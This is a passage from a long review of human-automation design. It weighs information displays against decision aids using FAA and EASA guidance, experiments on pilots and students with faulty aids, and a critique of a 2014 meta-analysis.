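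If the software shows only the probability, the physician has to do this weighing herself. If it shows a red flag when the probability exceeds the threshold, she has to ask whether the built-in balance suits this patient, who may be allergic to the usual antibiotic. If the software also orders the drug at that point, treatment goes ahead unless she cancels it.

Filters are the most deceptive case because they can remove choices without appearing to. The National Research Council describes one kind that highlights the relevant items and greys out the rest, and another that hides the rest. An operator can still consider a greyed-out item, but not a hidden one that she doesn't know exists. If prescribing software hides the drugs it rates as unsuitable without telling the physician, it has narrowed the options to a few. That is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, even if the designers call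 it a search filter. The physician has to suspect on her own that drugs are missing, because nothing on the screen prompts her to.

The FAA warns that problems can arise when users are restricted to automated options that don't fit the situation, but it also advises that decision aids reduce the number of options. A short list that users can expand to see every option would satisfy both.

### The argument for information automation

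The case for preferring information automation has three premises:

- Operators who choose an action themselves keep the situation in mind.
- Operators can accept a recommendation without looking at the evidence.
- When the analysis is wrong, operators still have a chance to catch the mistake before anyone acts on it.

Choosing does seem to require awareness, since nobody can compare options sensibly without knowing the relevant facts. But this premise is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's study, in which students understood the situation better when the computer did the selecting or shared it. A deeper problem is that automating information takes away thinking too. The FAA warns that when automation takes over some tasks, users may process less information or process it less deeply, and so understand the overall situation less well. For example, a physician who receives a finished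 diagnosis skips the reasoning that might have shown her which symptom didn't fit.

One argument for automating analysis is that machines should take over the thinking that people do badly. According to the National Research Council, air traffic controllers are poor at watching for rare events, projecting flight paths through space and time, and holding information in memory while solving a problem, and they tend to see what they expect to see. They are good at solving problems once they have accurate information that stays in view, especially problems that call for creativity or knowledge from other fields. If so, automating the analysis lets controllers concentrate on the work they do best. This argument is persuasive for projecting flight paths but less so for medical diagnosis, because reasoning from symptoms is a large part of a physician's skill.

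People do readily accept recommendations, but a physician can also accept a diagnosis without looking at the blood results behind it. The FAA recognises that automation bias affects information displays, and advises designers to make automated and non-automated cues equally prominent so that users look for evidence for and against before they act. The tendency to accept recommendations favours information automation only if people accept them more readily than they accept analyses.

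A physician given only a diagnosis must still work out a treatment, which may send her back to the chart to check the patient's allergies and other drugs. If she is given a recommendation, she can just agree to it. Designers can reduce this difference by presenting the evidence with the advice. The FAA wants decision aids to estimate their own certainty, explain that estimate, and keep the underlying data visible or accessible. Whether operators then look at the evidence is a question for experiments.

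The premise about catching mistakes fits the Boeing 737 MAX. Its MCAS software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the oncoming air, so a wrong reading could push the aircraft's nose down without any pilot choosing to do so. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, cites the two crashes as a case of excessive automation, and notes that the user manual did not describe MCAS and that pilots had no training in overriding it. If the software had only displayed its analysis, the crew could have compared it with their other instruments before acting.

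But the crew would have had the same chance if the software had recommended lowering the nose and waited for an answer. So the premise is a strong reason to prefer information to automatic action, but a much weaker one to prefer it to advice.

An operator's chance of catching a mistake also depends on what else she can see. When a computer recommends the wrong drug, correct test results on the screen can alert a physician to the error. But if the laboratory has swapped two patients' blood samples, she may reason correctly from the wrong results and choose the wrong drug herself, perhaps with more confidence than if a computer had suggested it. A filter can do as much harm by leaving out the one result that would have changed her mind, and a display that highlights the wrong item can draw her attention away from the right one.

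So wrong information can mislead as badly as wrong advice, and about every option at once. Designers have some ways to limit the damage. The National Research Council includes confidence estimates and integrity checks, which compare different sensors, among the features of information automation. The FAA also wants systems to indicate when data are missing, unreliable or invalid. These measures help with errors the system can detect, but the result from a swapped blood sample may look valid.

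### Three places to stop

Designers who accept the argument still have to decide how far automation should go. When Parasuraman and colleagues applied their model to air traffic control, they recommended a different limit for each stage, with the limit for decisions depending on the risk. The table compares their limits with FAA rule 3.11.8 and with a stricter policy that stops automation at analysis.

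| | Gathering and analysing information | Low-risk decisions | Uncertain and risky decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parasuraman and colleagues' profile | Highly automated, if reliable | Can be highly automated | At most, the system suggests a preferred option |
| FAA rule 3.11.8 | Not covered | Can be highly automated | At most, the system suggests a preferred option |
| Stopping at analysis | Highly automated | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |

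Suppose two aircraft will come too close in four minutes. All three approaches allow a display that projects the paths and marks the conflict. Under the strictest approach, automation stops at analysis, and the controller works out the solution alone. Under the other two, the software may also suggest turning one of the aircraft left by 20 degrees, but it may not send the instruction on its own. Practice in 1998 was close to the strictest approach. The National Research Council reports that machines did most of the sensing and displaying of aircraft positions, while controllers largely resolved conflicts themselves, with some automated assistance.

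The profile and the FAA rule agree on risky decisions, but they aren't independent. The FAA took its rule from the National Research Council's report, whose editors included Parasuraman and Wickens. The report's reasoning is that some actions have more predictable consequences than others. Handing an aircraft over to another controller is predictable and fairly safe, so software can do it. The result of an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

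A designer could follow rule 3.11.8, limiting automation to suggestions, and still build a system in which the operator does little except press a key. According to the National Research Council, a controller can carry out a suggestion manually, by speaking the instruction to the pilot, or by sending it over a data link with a single keystroke. Speaking the instruction at least requires the controller to read it. Sending it with a keystroke is hard to distinguish from level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, at which the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.

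Support for the stricter policy is hard to find in the FAA's rules. The closest is rule 3.14.6, under which decision aids should give people data for making judgements, not commands they must execute. But a suggestion the operator can decline isn't such a command, and the FAA elsewhere tells designers to rank alternatives in a recommended order.

Rule 3.14.1 goes further and recommends decision aids in many circumstances, including information overload, complex systems, uncertainty caused by limited data, and decisions in which emotion, limited memory or cognitive bias would interfere. This is compatible with rule 3.11.8, which restricts automation under uncertainty, if the machine advises and the person decides. Advice is more useful to an operator who is unsure what to do, but a machine that acts on poor data is more likely to do harm.

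Under rule 3.14.2, designers should avoid decision aids for tasks in which people excel, such as adapting to novel situations. The rule is hard to apply because uncertain situations are often novel. A physician with an incomplete chart may benefit from software that has learned from thousands of similar patients, but not if her patient has a disease that was unknown when the software was written. The two cases can look alike at the time. The FAA wants decision aids to alert users to problems the aids can't handle. That would solve the difficulty if designers could rely on the aids to recognise such problems.

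### Are stages and levels useful to designers?

Some researchers doubt that designers should sort automation into stages and levels. To support this doubt, Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, quote a 2013 report on flight decks. It describes several airlines that began with policies based on a strict hierarchy of automation levels. The airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed, because pilots can switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features separately or in combination. They revised their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation.

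Engineers who automate oil drilling were no more enthusiastic. One of their technical groups had spent five or six meetings reviewing the levels of automation proposed by Sheridan and Verplank and by Endsley and Kaber. At a workshop in 2014, a speaker asked whether anyone found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson asked the speaker to confirm that he had understood correctly, the speaker said the group considered levels an abstraction that was not "fit for purpose".

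Both examples are stronger evidence against a single hierarchy of levels than against the line between information and decisions. An airline can drop the hierarchy and still ask whether a display gives the pilot information or instructions. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge that researchers could use separate hierarchies for separate stages, but fear that this would only describe each unique case, without general predictions to help a designer.

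They also object that the framework omits questions designers have to answer. While planning how people would run highly automated nuclear plants, they had to consider whether operators should deal with many separate automated agents or one that represents them all, and whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance on either question in the research on levels of automation. A preference for information over decisions would not have helped, because a crew can be confused about who is talking to the machine whether it gives them data or advice.

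Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues would instead start by asking how the person and the machine depend on each other. In their method, coactive design, designers analyze these dependencies to work out what to automate. In the hospital, the diagnosis software may need the physician to enter the patient's recent trip abroad, and the physician may need to know that the software hasn't taken the trip into account. Classifying the software as "analysis" would reveal neither need. But coactive design requires a detailed study of each task, whereas a designer can apply the four stages in an afternoon.

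Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, objects that levels of automation imply a trade-off between automation and human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and argues that designers should often aim for a lot of both. For example, a surgical robot can be highly automated and still give the surgeon finer control of an incision. He allows for exceptions, such as airbags, which must deploy too fast for anyone to intervene, and piano playing, which people want to master for themselves.

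This is a good objection to any scale on which more automation always means less control, but it is less fair to the four stages. Shneiderman writes that they still imply that full automation is the goal, yet Parasuraman and colleagues recommended that machines only make suggestions when decisions are risky. His robot example also fits their model, since the surgeon makes the decision and the machine helps carry it out. The critics also disagree on a replacement. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which he attributes to Johnson and colleagues, and wants designers to think of people as operating their devices.

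David Kaber, who worked with Endsley on the experiments described earlier, has defended the framework while admitting many of its faults. One of the conceptual criticisms he discusses, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, is that levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's reply, his two reasons for keeping the framework are that levels are "handy" and that researchers should not discard them before they have something better. He also wants more detailed models, which he expects to predict performance better.

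Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a model that predicts poorly isn't useful, especially in safety-critical work, and that lacking a replacement is no reason to keep it. They doubt that more detail would help after 65 years of research. Researchers dispute the evidence on how well the framework predicts performance, and most of the experiments behind it used students and simple tasks.

Their answer is convincing if a designer wants to use a level to predict how operators will perform. The National Research Council described its own scales as qualitative and relative, which makes them a poor basis for such predictions. But designers also need to work out what a system leaves for the operator to do, and the distinction between information and decisions helps with that, even if they can't predict performance from it alone. The hard cases show that they have to do this for each output separately,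 since a single product can contain a harmless display, a threshold with a judgment built into it and a filter that hides options.

### Europe's levels for AI in aviation

Regulators still classify automation by level. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) places AI systems that augment or assist people in Level 1. Level 2, which it calls "human-AI teaming", includes systems that make decisions automatically while a person oversees them. In June 2026 the agency extended its guidance to Level 3, "advanced automation", according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Some Level 3 systems may operate with the user in another place or not present at all.

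The boundary between Levels 1 and 2, which separates helping a person decide from deciding for them, is close to the limit in FAA rule 3.11.8. Aviation Today (2021) reported when the first guidance came out that Level 1 covers human augmentation and help with decision-making and action selection. A system that recommends a new route to a pilot therefore belongs in Level 1, as does one that only displays the weather. Designers who want to stop at analysis would have to draw another line within Level 1.

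The two agencies also differ on whether automation may cross the boundary. Under the FAA's rule, it should not do so for risky tasks. EASA allows systems beyond the boundary, but says they need new human factors guidance and design principles to make the interaction safe. The European approach therefore lets designers automate more, and it depends more on whether the person overseeing the system can actually oversee it. Shneiderman would presumably also object to the word "teaming".

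None of this is binding yet. EASA published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025, and Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that they cover Levels 1 and 2. Public comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet responded to them. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation.

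One of the systems that EASA examined at a conference that month shows how much software can do without crossing the line from information into decisions. Kairós Aeroespacial designed FOR-DEC AI to help cockpit crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. AVweb quotes the company as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The software can still influence the pilot's decision a great deal, depending on which options it compares and how it orders them.

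## Experiments comparing information with recommendations

If operators do better with information than with recommendations, the difference should appear when the automation fails. Since 1990, several research groups have tested this by giving some people an aid that describes the situation and others an aid that recommends an action. Most of the results favour information. But the experiments are small, one of the most detailed found no difference, and researchers have used "failure" to mean two different things.

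### Wrong advice and breakdowns

If the hospital's software proposes penicillin for a patient who is allergic to it, the physician has to notice the error and reject the advice, although nothing on the screen looks unusual. A server failure is immediately obvious to her, but she then has to diagnose and treat the patient alone.

Wrong advice mainly tests whether operators check the machine's recommendations, while return-to-manual performance after a breakdown measures whether they still have the awareness and skill to do the job themselves. An operator can be good at one and bad at the other. An experienced physician who has kept all her skill may still sign a bad proposal at the end of a long shift, and a trainee who checks every proposal against the chart may not know what to prescribe without a proposal.

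The argument for information automation covers two kinds of failure, wrong advice and breakdowns. It assumes that people accept recommendations without examining them, which is a problem when the advice is wrong. It also assumes that people stay aware by making choices themselves, which matters most when the automation breaks down. An experiment on one kind of failure is therefore weak evidence about the other.

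In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues compared wrong advice with missing advice. Participants ran a simulated process with the help of an automated aid. After several correct diagnoses, the aid gave some participants a wrong diagnosis and others none. Both failures reduced accuracy, but the wrong diagnosis reduced it much more. An experiment that only switches an aid off will therefore probably understate the harm the aid can do.

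### Pilots with ice on the wing or the tail

In the best-known comparison of information with recommendations, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator while ice built up on the aircraft.

Ice on a wing can make it stall, or suddenly lose much of its lift, at a speed that would normally be safe. Ice can also stall the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back that keeps the nose from dropping. The usual recoveries are nearly opposite. After a wing stall the pilot lowers the nose and adds power, while after a tailplane stall the pilot pulls back on the controls and retracts the flaps. A pilot who mistakes one stall for the other can make it worse.

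The mistake is easy to make because pilots often cannot see the tailplane from the cockpit. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of regional airline pilots for the same research programme. Of the 386 who replied, 93% said looking for ice was their main way of detecting and diagnosing it. Only about 6% of the pilots surveyed replied, so the exact percentage may not be typical, but an aid that reports ice on the tail would clearly be useful.

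Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches. Ice formed on the wing in eight, on the tailplane in eight, and not at all in four. The simulator moved and reproduced the shaking that ice causes in the airframe or the controls, so pilots always had some evidence of their own. The experimenters also varied when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

Nine of the pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and the other nine had a command display that showed how to respond. The information was right 70% of the time, so it was wrong on roughly six of the 20 approaches.

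In one of those six, the pilot might be a few minutes from the runway, with the control column shaking, when the aid wrongly identifies ice on the tailplane as ice on the wing. The status display shows "wing". The pilot works out that this calls for lowering the nose and adding power, and may realise while doing so that a shaking column doesn't fit with ice on the wing. The command display shows an instruction to lower the nose and add power, which the pilot can follow without thinking about where the ice is.

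When the aids were right, both groups handled the ice better than the pilots who had no aid. When the aids were wrong, both groups did worse than those pilots. Bragg and colleagues give the stall rates without separating the two displays:

| | Encounters ending in a stall |
| --- | --- |
| No aid | 30.0% |
| Aid right | 18.1% |
| Aid wrong | 88.9% |

These figures give a rough expected stall rate, for an aid that is 70% reliable, of 0.7 × 18.1% + 0.3 × 88.9%, or about 39%, so on average the pilots would have been safer without it. The aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match having no aid. Pilots would also trust a more reliable aid more, which could make its errors more dangerous, but even if they stalled every time it was wrong, the break-even point would rise only to about 85%.

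Wrong information harmed the pilots' performance most with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar. According to Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, performance suffered mainly because the pilots followed the aid even though the movements they could feel contradicted it.

This is good evidence for preferring information, and it comes from professionals doing something close to their job. But the status display left the pilots very little to decide, as a diagnosis of anaphylaxis does for a physician. The experiment therefore compared an instruction with a fact from which a trained pilot can derive the instruction. If the displays differed only in this, having to derive the instruction was enough to reduce the harm.

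It is unclear whether the two displays differed only in this. Bragg and colleagues, who include Sarter, write that the command group received the appropriate response and the status group received the location of the ice. Manzey and colleagues write that the command display also gave the location. If the command display did not give the location, the command group had less information to check their instruction against, which may explain part of the difference between the groups.

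Sarter and Schroeder concluded that designers in high-risk fields may do better with status displays unless they can assume a perfectly reliable aid. Bragg and colleagues qualified this a year later, suggesting that a command display may be preferable when a pilot must respond to a stall immediately, and a status display when there is more time or when a wrong action would have very severe consequences. These conditions can easily conflict, since a stall close to the ground requires an immediate response and a wrong action there could be disastrous.

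### Wrong advice in other tasks

The oldest of these experiments is Crocoll and Coury's *Status or recommendation* (1990). In a simulated air defence task, participants had to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. The aid gave some participants status information about the aircraft and others a recommended identification. The aid was sometimes wrong, and its errors harmed performance more when it recommended an identification than when it gave only status information.

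Researchers usually cite this result as evidence against decision automation, but identifying an aircraft is different from deciding what to do about it. In the four-stage model, an identification seems more like the result of an analysis than a decision. The usual reading is defensible because calling an aircraft hostile may settle whether to shoot at it. The experiment may also have compared raw information with a finished conclusion, in which case it shows a danger within information automation.

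Layton, Smith and McCoy's *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for en-route flight planning* (1994) tested three versions of flight-planning software with 30 airline pilots, who had to change their route in flight because of bad weather. In the first version, pilots sketched their own routes and the computer calculated consequences such as fuel use and arrival time. In the second, they could also set constraints and ask the computer for a route that met them. The third proposed a route immediately, without a request.

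In one scenario the computer proposed a poor route because it did not account for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who saw the proposal immediately were more likely to choose a poor route than pilots who had to sketch their own, although both groups could examine the same weather. The early proposal seems to have influenced how pilots looked at the weather, which suggests that the timing of a recommendation matters as well as its content. A physician who forms her own view before opening the software's proposal might be less likely to be misled than one who sees the proposal first, even if both read the same screens.

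Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007) tested automated aids that were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. Under time pressure, eighteen participants chose which friendly artillery unit should fire at which enemy target. They worked manually, with information automation, or with one of three levels of decision automation, the highest of which recommended a single best choice.

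Reliable aids of every kind helped. When the aid that was 80% reliable gave wrong output, participants lost more accuracy with all three levels of decision automation than with information automation. Manzey and colleagues report that the loss was greatest when the aid gave a specific recommendation. With the 60% reliable aid, wrong output also reduced accuracy under information automation. Information automation therefore had an advantage only when the aid was fairly reliable, and removing the recommendation cannot make a system safe if its sensors are wrong 40% of the time.

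### A wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

Manzey and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. When the advice was wrong, they found no difference between automation that gave information and automation that gave decisions. Their 56 engineering students supervised the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. When an alarm came on, a student had to work out which of nine faults had occurred in the oxygen or nitrogen supply, order the right repair, and keep the gas within limits during the one-minute repair. Meanwhile, the student had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

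The experiment had four groups of 14 students. One group worked without an aid throughout. The second group had an aid that diagnosed the fault, which is information automation. The third group's aid also listed the actions to take, and the fourth group's aid also carried out those actions once the student confirmed. The students trained for a day and, on the next day, worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults each. The aids were available only in the three middle blocks.

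During those blocks, the aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly. Near the end, they diagnosed one other fault wrongly. The experimenters had warned the students that the aid was not perfectly reliable and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and recommended actions | Diagnosis, recommended actions and implementation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average time to order the right repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
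| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 identified the additional fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to diagnose. In every other group, a wrong diagnosis from the aid misled between a third and a half of the students, whether or not a recommendation came with it. Adding recommended actions to the diagnosis also made almost no difference while the aid was working. Students were faster only when the aid also carried out the actions.

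The error rates may have been similar because the mistake was in the diagnosis, which all three aids displayed. Manzey and colleagues counted an error when a student ordered the wrong repair, which followed from the diagnosis alone, so the recommended actions could do little further harm. As with the swapped blood samples, the mistake occurred before the operator had anything to decide.

The groups were also too small to rule out a difference. If six of 14 students in one group followed a wrong diagnosis, 12 of 14 in another would have to follow it for the difference to be statistically significant by Fisher's exact test. The result is good evidence that wrong information is dangerous, because the students without an aid did so much better, but only weak evidence that adding a recommendation does not increase the danger.

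The aids did affect how carefully students checked. Students had to click on a reading to see it, and it disappeared after ten seconds, so the researchers knew which readings each student had looked at. All the groups checked simple faults about equally well. For the most complex faults, a full check required students to adjust the system and watch what happened, and those whose aid would carry out the repair skipped more of these steps. They also accepted diagnoses faster, although their diagnoses were no better than the other groups'.

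Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. The students who caught the error spent longer on readings that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed.

A second experiment, with 88 students who all had the most automated aid, investigated such cases. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and the student then answered questions about the readings. Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway.

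This is a problem for the FAA's advice to keep the underlying data visible, because these students had just opened the data themselves. A record that every reading was open on the screen would be weak evidence that anyone had checked the readings.

### When the aid is gone

Manzey and colleagues also tested what happened when the aid broke down. In the last block of the first experiment, all the students worked without an aid, as they had in the first block. The researchers compared the two blocks to see what each group had gained or lost.

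None of the groups became worse at diagnosing faults. Having an aid that recommended actions did no measurable harm. The students who had carried out the actions themselves, with or without a recommendation, kept the oxygen within limits better in the last block than in the first. The students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this weak, because the difference was significant only when they compared these students with the other two aided groups combined.

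Performance in the breakdown therefore depended on who had carried out the actions. This fits Endsley and Kaber's finding that students recovered better when they had still done some of the implementation. It seems harder to reconcile with Casner and colleagues' finding that airline pilots' hand-flying held up better than their thinking, but those pilots had years of practice. The students in the capsule experiment had learned to stabilise the capsule the day before, and those with the most automated aid then hardly did it for two hours. Automating the execution of a skill may be safer once people have thoroughly learned it.

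Manzey and colleagues concluded that medium levels of automation are a reasonable compromise, giving as their example the aid that diagnosed the fault and recommended actions. A designer who followed them would automate one stage beyond providing information.

An earlier experiment with nearly the same task had the opposite result. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that also carried them out unless the participant vetoed them. After the aid broke down completely, participants who had used the more automated version did better, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues point out that the fixed waiting period for a veto gave those participants time to check, and that practice strongly affected the results, though they later cite the experiment as agreeing with their own. The waiting period may explain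 the benefit, since it removed any reason to hurry. A designer could add the same delay to an aid that only recommends actions or provides information.

The failures in a robotic arm experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) are harder to classify. The 36 participants moved a simulated arm to a target, playing the role of a payload specialist, an astronaut responsible for a spacecraft's cargo or experiments. One kind of automation recommended which camera to use, and another controlled the arm's path. In some runs the path control failed, and in others a separate system failed to keep the arm away from hazards.

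When everything worked, automation at later stages improved performance and reduced workload, but when a system failed, it led to severe consequences. Li and colleagues recommend a medium stage of automation and warn of catastrophes when failures go unnoticed or are hard to recover from. Wrong advice is hard to notice, while a breakdown is hard to recover from. An arm that drifts off its path poses both problems, as do many real failures. The result supports caution about automation that acts, but it can't show whether a system should recommend actions or only provide information.

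The evidence from these experiments is therefore much thinner for breakdowns than for wrong advice:

| Experiment | Failure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crocoll and Coury | Wrong advice | Recommended identifications did more harm than status information |
| Layton and colleagues | Wrong advice | An immediate proposal led more pilots to a poor route |
| Sarter and Schroeder | Wrong advice | Both displays did harm, and the command display did more |
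| Rovira and colleagues | Wrong advice | Decision automation did more harm at 80% reliability; at 60%, information automation did harm too |
| Manzey and colleagues | Wrong advice | No significant difference between the aids |
| Manzey and colleagues | Breakdown | Worse manual control only after automated implementation |
| Lorenz and colleagues | Breakdown | Better performance after the more automated aid |
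| Li and colleagues | Failed path control or hazard avoidance | Later stages led to severe costs |

Neither of the breakdown experiments found that recommendations left people less able to work alone than information did. Lorenz and colleagues didn't test an aid that only gave information, and both groups improved in Manzey and colleagues' experiment. The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments nevertheless found that the main danger arises when automation moves from information to decisions.

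### Students, short training and frequent failures

Apart from the two experiments with pilots, the participants were mostly students who had learned the task just for the study. Experienced operators have their own expectations, so a wrong diagnosis may seem odd to them before they have checked anything, and they may be more confident in rejecting it. But experience isn't a reliable safeguard, since commercial pilots in the icing experiment followed a faulty aid into a stall.

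Experiments on students with a day's training also can't show what happens to skills over a career. Manzey and colleagues note that some effects take months or years to develop at work, while their laboratory sessions lasted only a few hours, so they may have underestimated the harm a breakdown does. A physician who has accepted treatment proposals for five years might find it hard to choose a drug alone, even though students could still run the capsule after accepting recommendations for two hours.

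The aids in these experiments also failed far more often than would be acceptable in most products. The icing aid was wrong three times in ten, and Rovira and colleagues' aids two or four times in ten. Participants who keep seeing errors learn to be careful. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, 44 students saw the aid fail at the start, and another 44 saw no failure until the end. Two students in the first group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine in the second. The early failure also made students check more thoroughly for the rest of the session, even after their trust had recovered.

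Frequent failures therefore probably make people look more careful than they would be with a product that hardly ever fails. They also make the aids look worse on average, because the aids are wrong in a large share of trials. The 39% stall rate estimated for the icing aid comes from an aid that failed too often for any airline to buy it. If the aid were right 99% of the time, and the stall rates when it was right and when it was wrong stayed the same, pilots would stall in about 19% of encounters, against 30% without it. At that reliability, a command display might do better overall than a status display if it has some advantage when it is right.

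The second experiment did not show that people become less careful after a long run of correct advice, as would be expected. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could be due to chance, and 20 faults in two hours is a short record. Like Endsley and Kaber's, these experiments don't show how an operator will respond to the first error in a year.

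In the capsule experiments, the readings also unmistakably contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and a trained student could get the relevant ones with a few clicks. At work, the evidence is often ambiguous or requires another test. A physician who doubts a diagnosis may have to order a scan and wait until the next day. When checking takes that much time or effort, people will presumably check less, whether the software has given them a diagnosis or a recommended action.

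## The 2014 meta-analysis and the dispute over it

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Their meta-analysis is the main statistical evidence for the routine-failure trade-off. It is also usually cited for the claim that the danger grows sharply when a machine goes from analysing a situation to choosing an action. The averages lean in the direction the trade-off predicts, but the evidence for a sharp boundary is much weaker than the published figures suggest. Researchers also disagree about whether any of the findings apply to trained operators at work.

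### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis normally averages effect sizes, which measure how much better or worse people did. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual control at the bottom, and then by outcome, such as how well people did after the automation failed. Two conditions tied on outcome unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

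They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. It runs from −1 (opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). Suppose a hospital tests three programs. The first diagnoses, the second also recommends a treatment, and the third also runs the pump that delivers it. When the software breaks down, physicians who had used the third program do significantly worse than those who had used the first or second, and those two groups do not differ from each other.

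| Program | Rank by degree of automation | Rank by performance after the breakdown (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosis | 1 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis and recommendation | 2 | 2.5 |
| Diagnosis, recommendation and pump | 3 | 1 |

Three programs make three pairs. The first two programs tie on performance, so that pair counts neither way. In each of the other two pairs, the more automated program has the lower performance rank, so the rankings disagree twice and never agree. The version of tau that allows for ties takes agreements minus disagreements, and divides by the square root of the number of untied pairs in one ranking times the number in the other:

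τ = (0 − 2) / √(3 × 2) ≈ −0.82

Each experiment contributed one tau for every outcome it measured. Onnasch and colleagues averaged the taus for each outcome and used a one-tailed t test to see whether the average differed from zero in the direction they predicted.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | Published p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 | < .001 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 | .031 |
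| Subjective workload | 12 | −.24 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |

### How strong the averages are

The result for routine performance is solid. Tau was positive in 12 of the 16 experiments and negative in only one. This is also the least surprising result, because researchers tend to build aids that improve performance when they work.

The other results are weaker. For return-to-manual performance, five of the nine taus are negative, one is positive, and three are at or near zero. A one-tailed test is defensible because Onnasch and colleagues had predicted the direction, but it makes significance easier to reach. With a two-tailed test, p would be about .06 for return-to-manual performance and .10 for situation awareness.

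The workload result seems to contain an error. The published t statistic of −1.28 for 12 experiments corresponds to a one-tailed p of about .11, twice the printed value. Two of the experiments found that workload rose strongly with more automation, so this average gives little support to the common belief that automation reduces the operator's workload.

Ranking by significance also discards the size of an effect. A condition that is slightly but reliably worse gets the same rank as one that is far worse, and a real difference that a small experiment failed to detect becomes a tie. Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated some trends for this reason. An average tau of −.34 therefore indicates that performance after a breakdown tends to fall as automation increases, but not by how much. A designer can't use the meta-analysis to weigh faster treatment on most days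 against worse treatment when the software is down.

The meta-analysis is also limited by its measure of performance under failure, return-to-manual performance, which covers only complete breakdowns. If participants followed wrong advice, that could count as evidence of poor situation awareness, but not as poor performance under failure. Three of the experiments in which wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information (Crocoll and Coury's, Sarter and Schroeder's, and Rovira and colleagues') have no return-to-manual figure. The main comparison includes them only as evidence that automation helps when it works. The meta-analysis's result on failures therefore leaves out some of the best evidence for preferring information to recommendations.

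### The critical boundary

Six of the 18 experiments compared automation that supports analysis with automation that supports the selection of an action. For these six, Onnasch and colleagues reported an average tau of +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance. They concluded that operators become much more vulnerable once a machine makes some of the choices. They suggested that choosing may keep operators aware because of the generation effect, the tendency to remember things better when one has produced them oneself.

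A tau of −.90 would be an impressive result from six experiments. But the table of individual experiments appears to give return-to-manual figures for only two of them. Manzey and colleagues' space capsule experiment has a tau of −.816, and a 2011 experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey has a tau of −1. Their average is −.91, close enough to the published figure to suggest that it comes from these two alone. This is an inference from the table, since the meta-analysis presents the figure as the result for all six. (The routine figure is harder to reproduce. The six values in the table average +.74, not +.68.)

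Onnasch and Manzey worked on both experiments as well as on the meta-analysis. Such overlap is common and not improper, but it means that no independent group contributed to the result on which the boundary depends. Much of the overall result also depends on these two experiments. The average for the other seven is −.17, and the same one-tailed test gives a p of about .14.

In the results that Manzey and colleagues reported for the space capsule experiment, the drop in performance came between aids that recommended actions and aids that implemented them, not at this boundary. After the breakdown, only the students whose aid had carried out the actions did slightly worse than at the start. The hospital example has the same pattern, which gives the same tau. The meta-analysis does not list the ranks behind its −.816, and other rankings could produce that value.

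A tau for a whole experiment can't show where performance drops. If the drop comes only when the machine starts to act, an experiment that includes information, recommendation and action will still have a negative tau and still count as crossing the boundary between information and decisions.

The proposed explanation, that choosing actions maintains situation awareness, also has little support. If it were right, situation awareness should fall most clearly in the experiments that cross the boundary. Only three of those six experiments have a figure for situation awareness, and the figures are 0, 0 and −.71. They average −.24, slightly weaker than the −.29 for all experiments.

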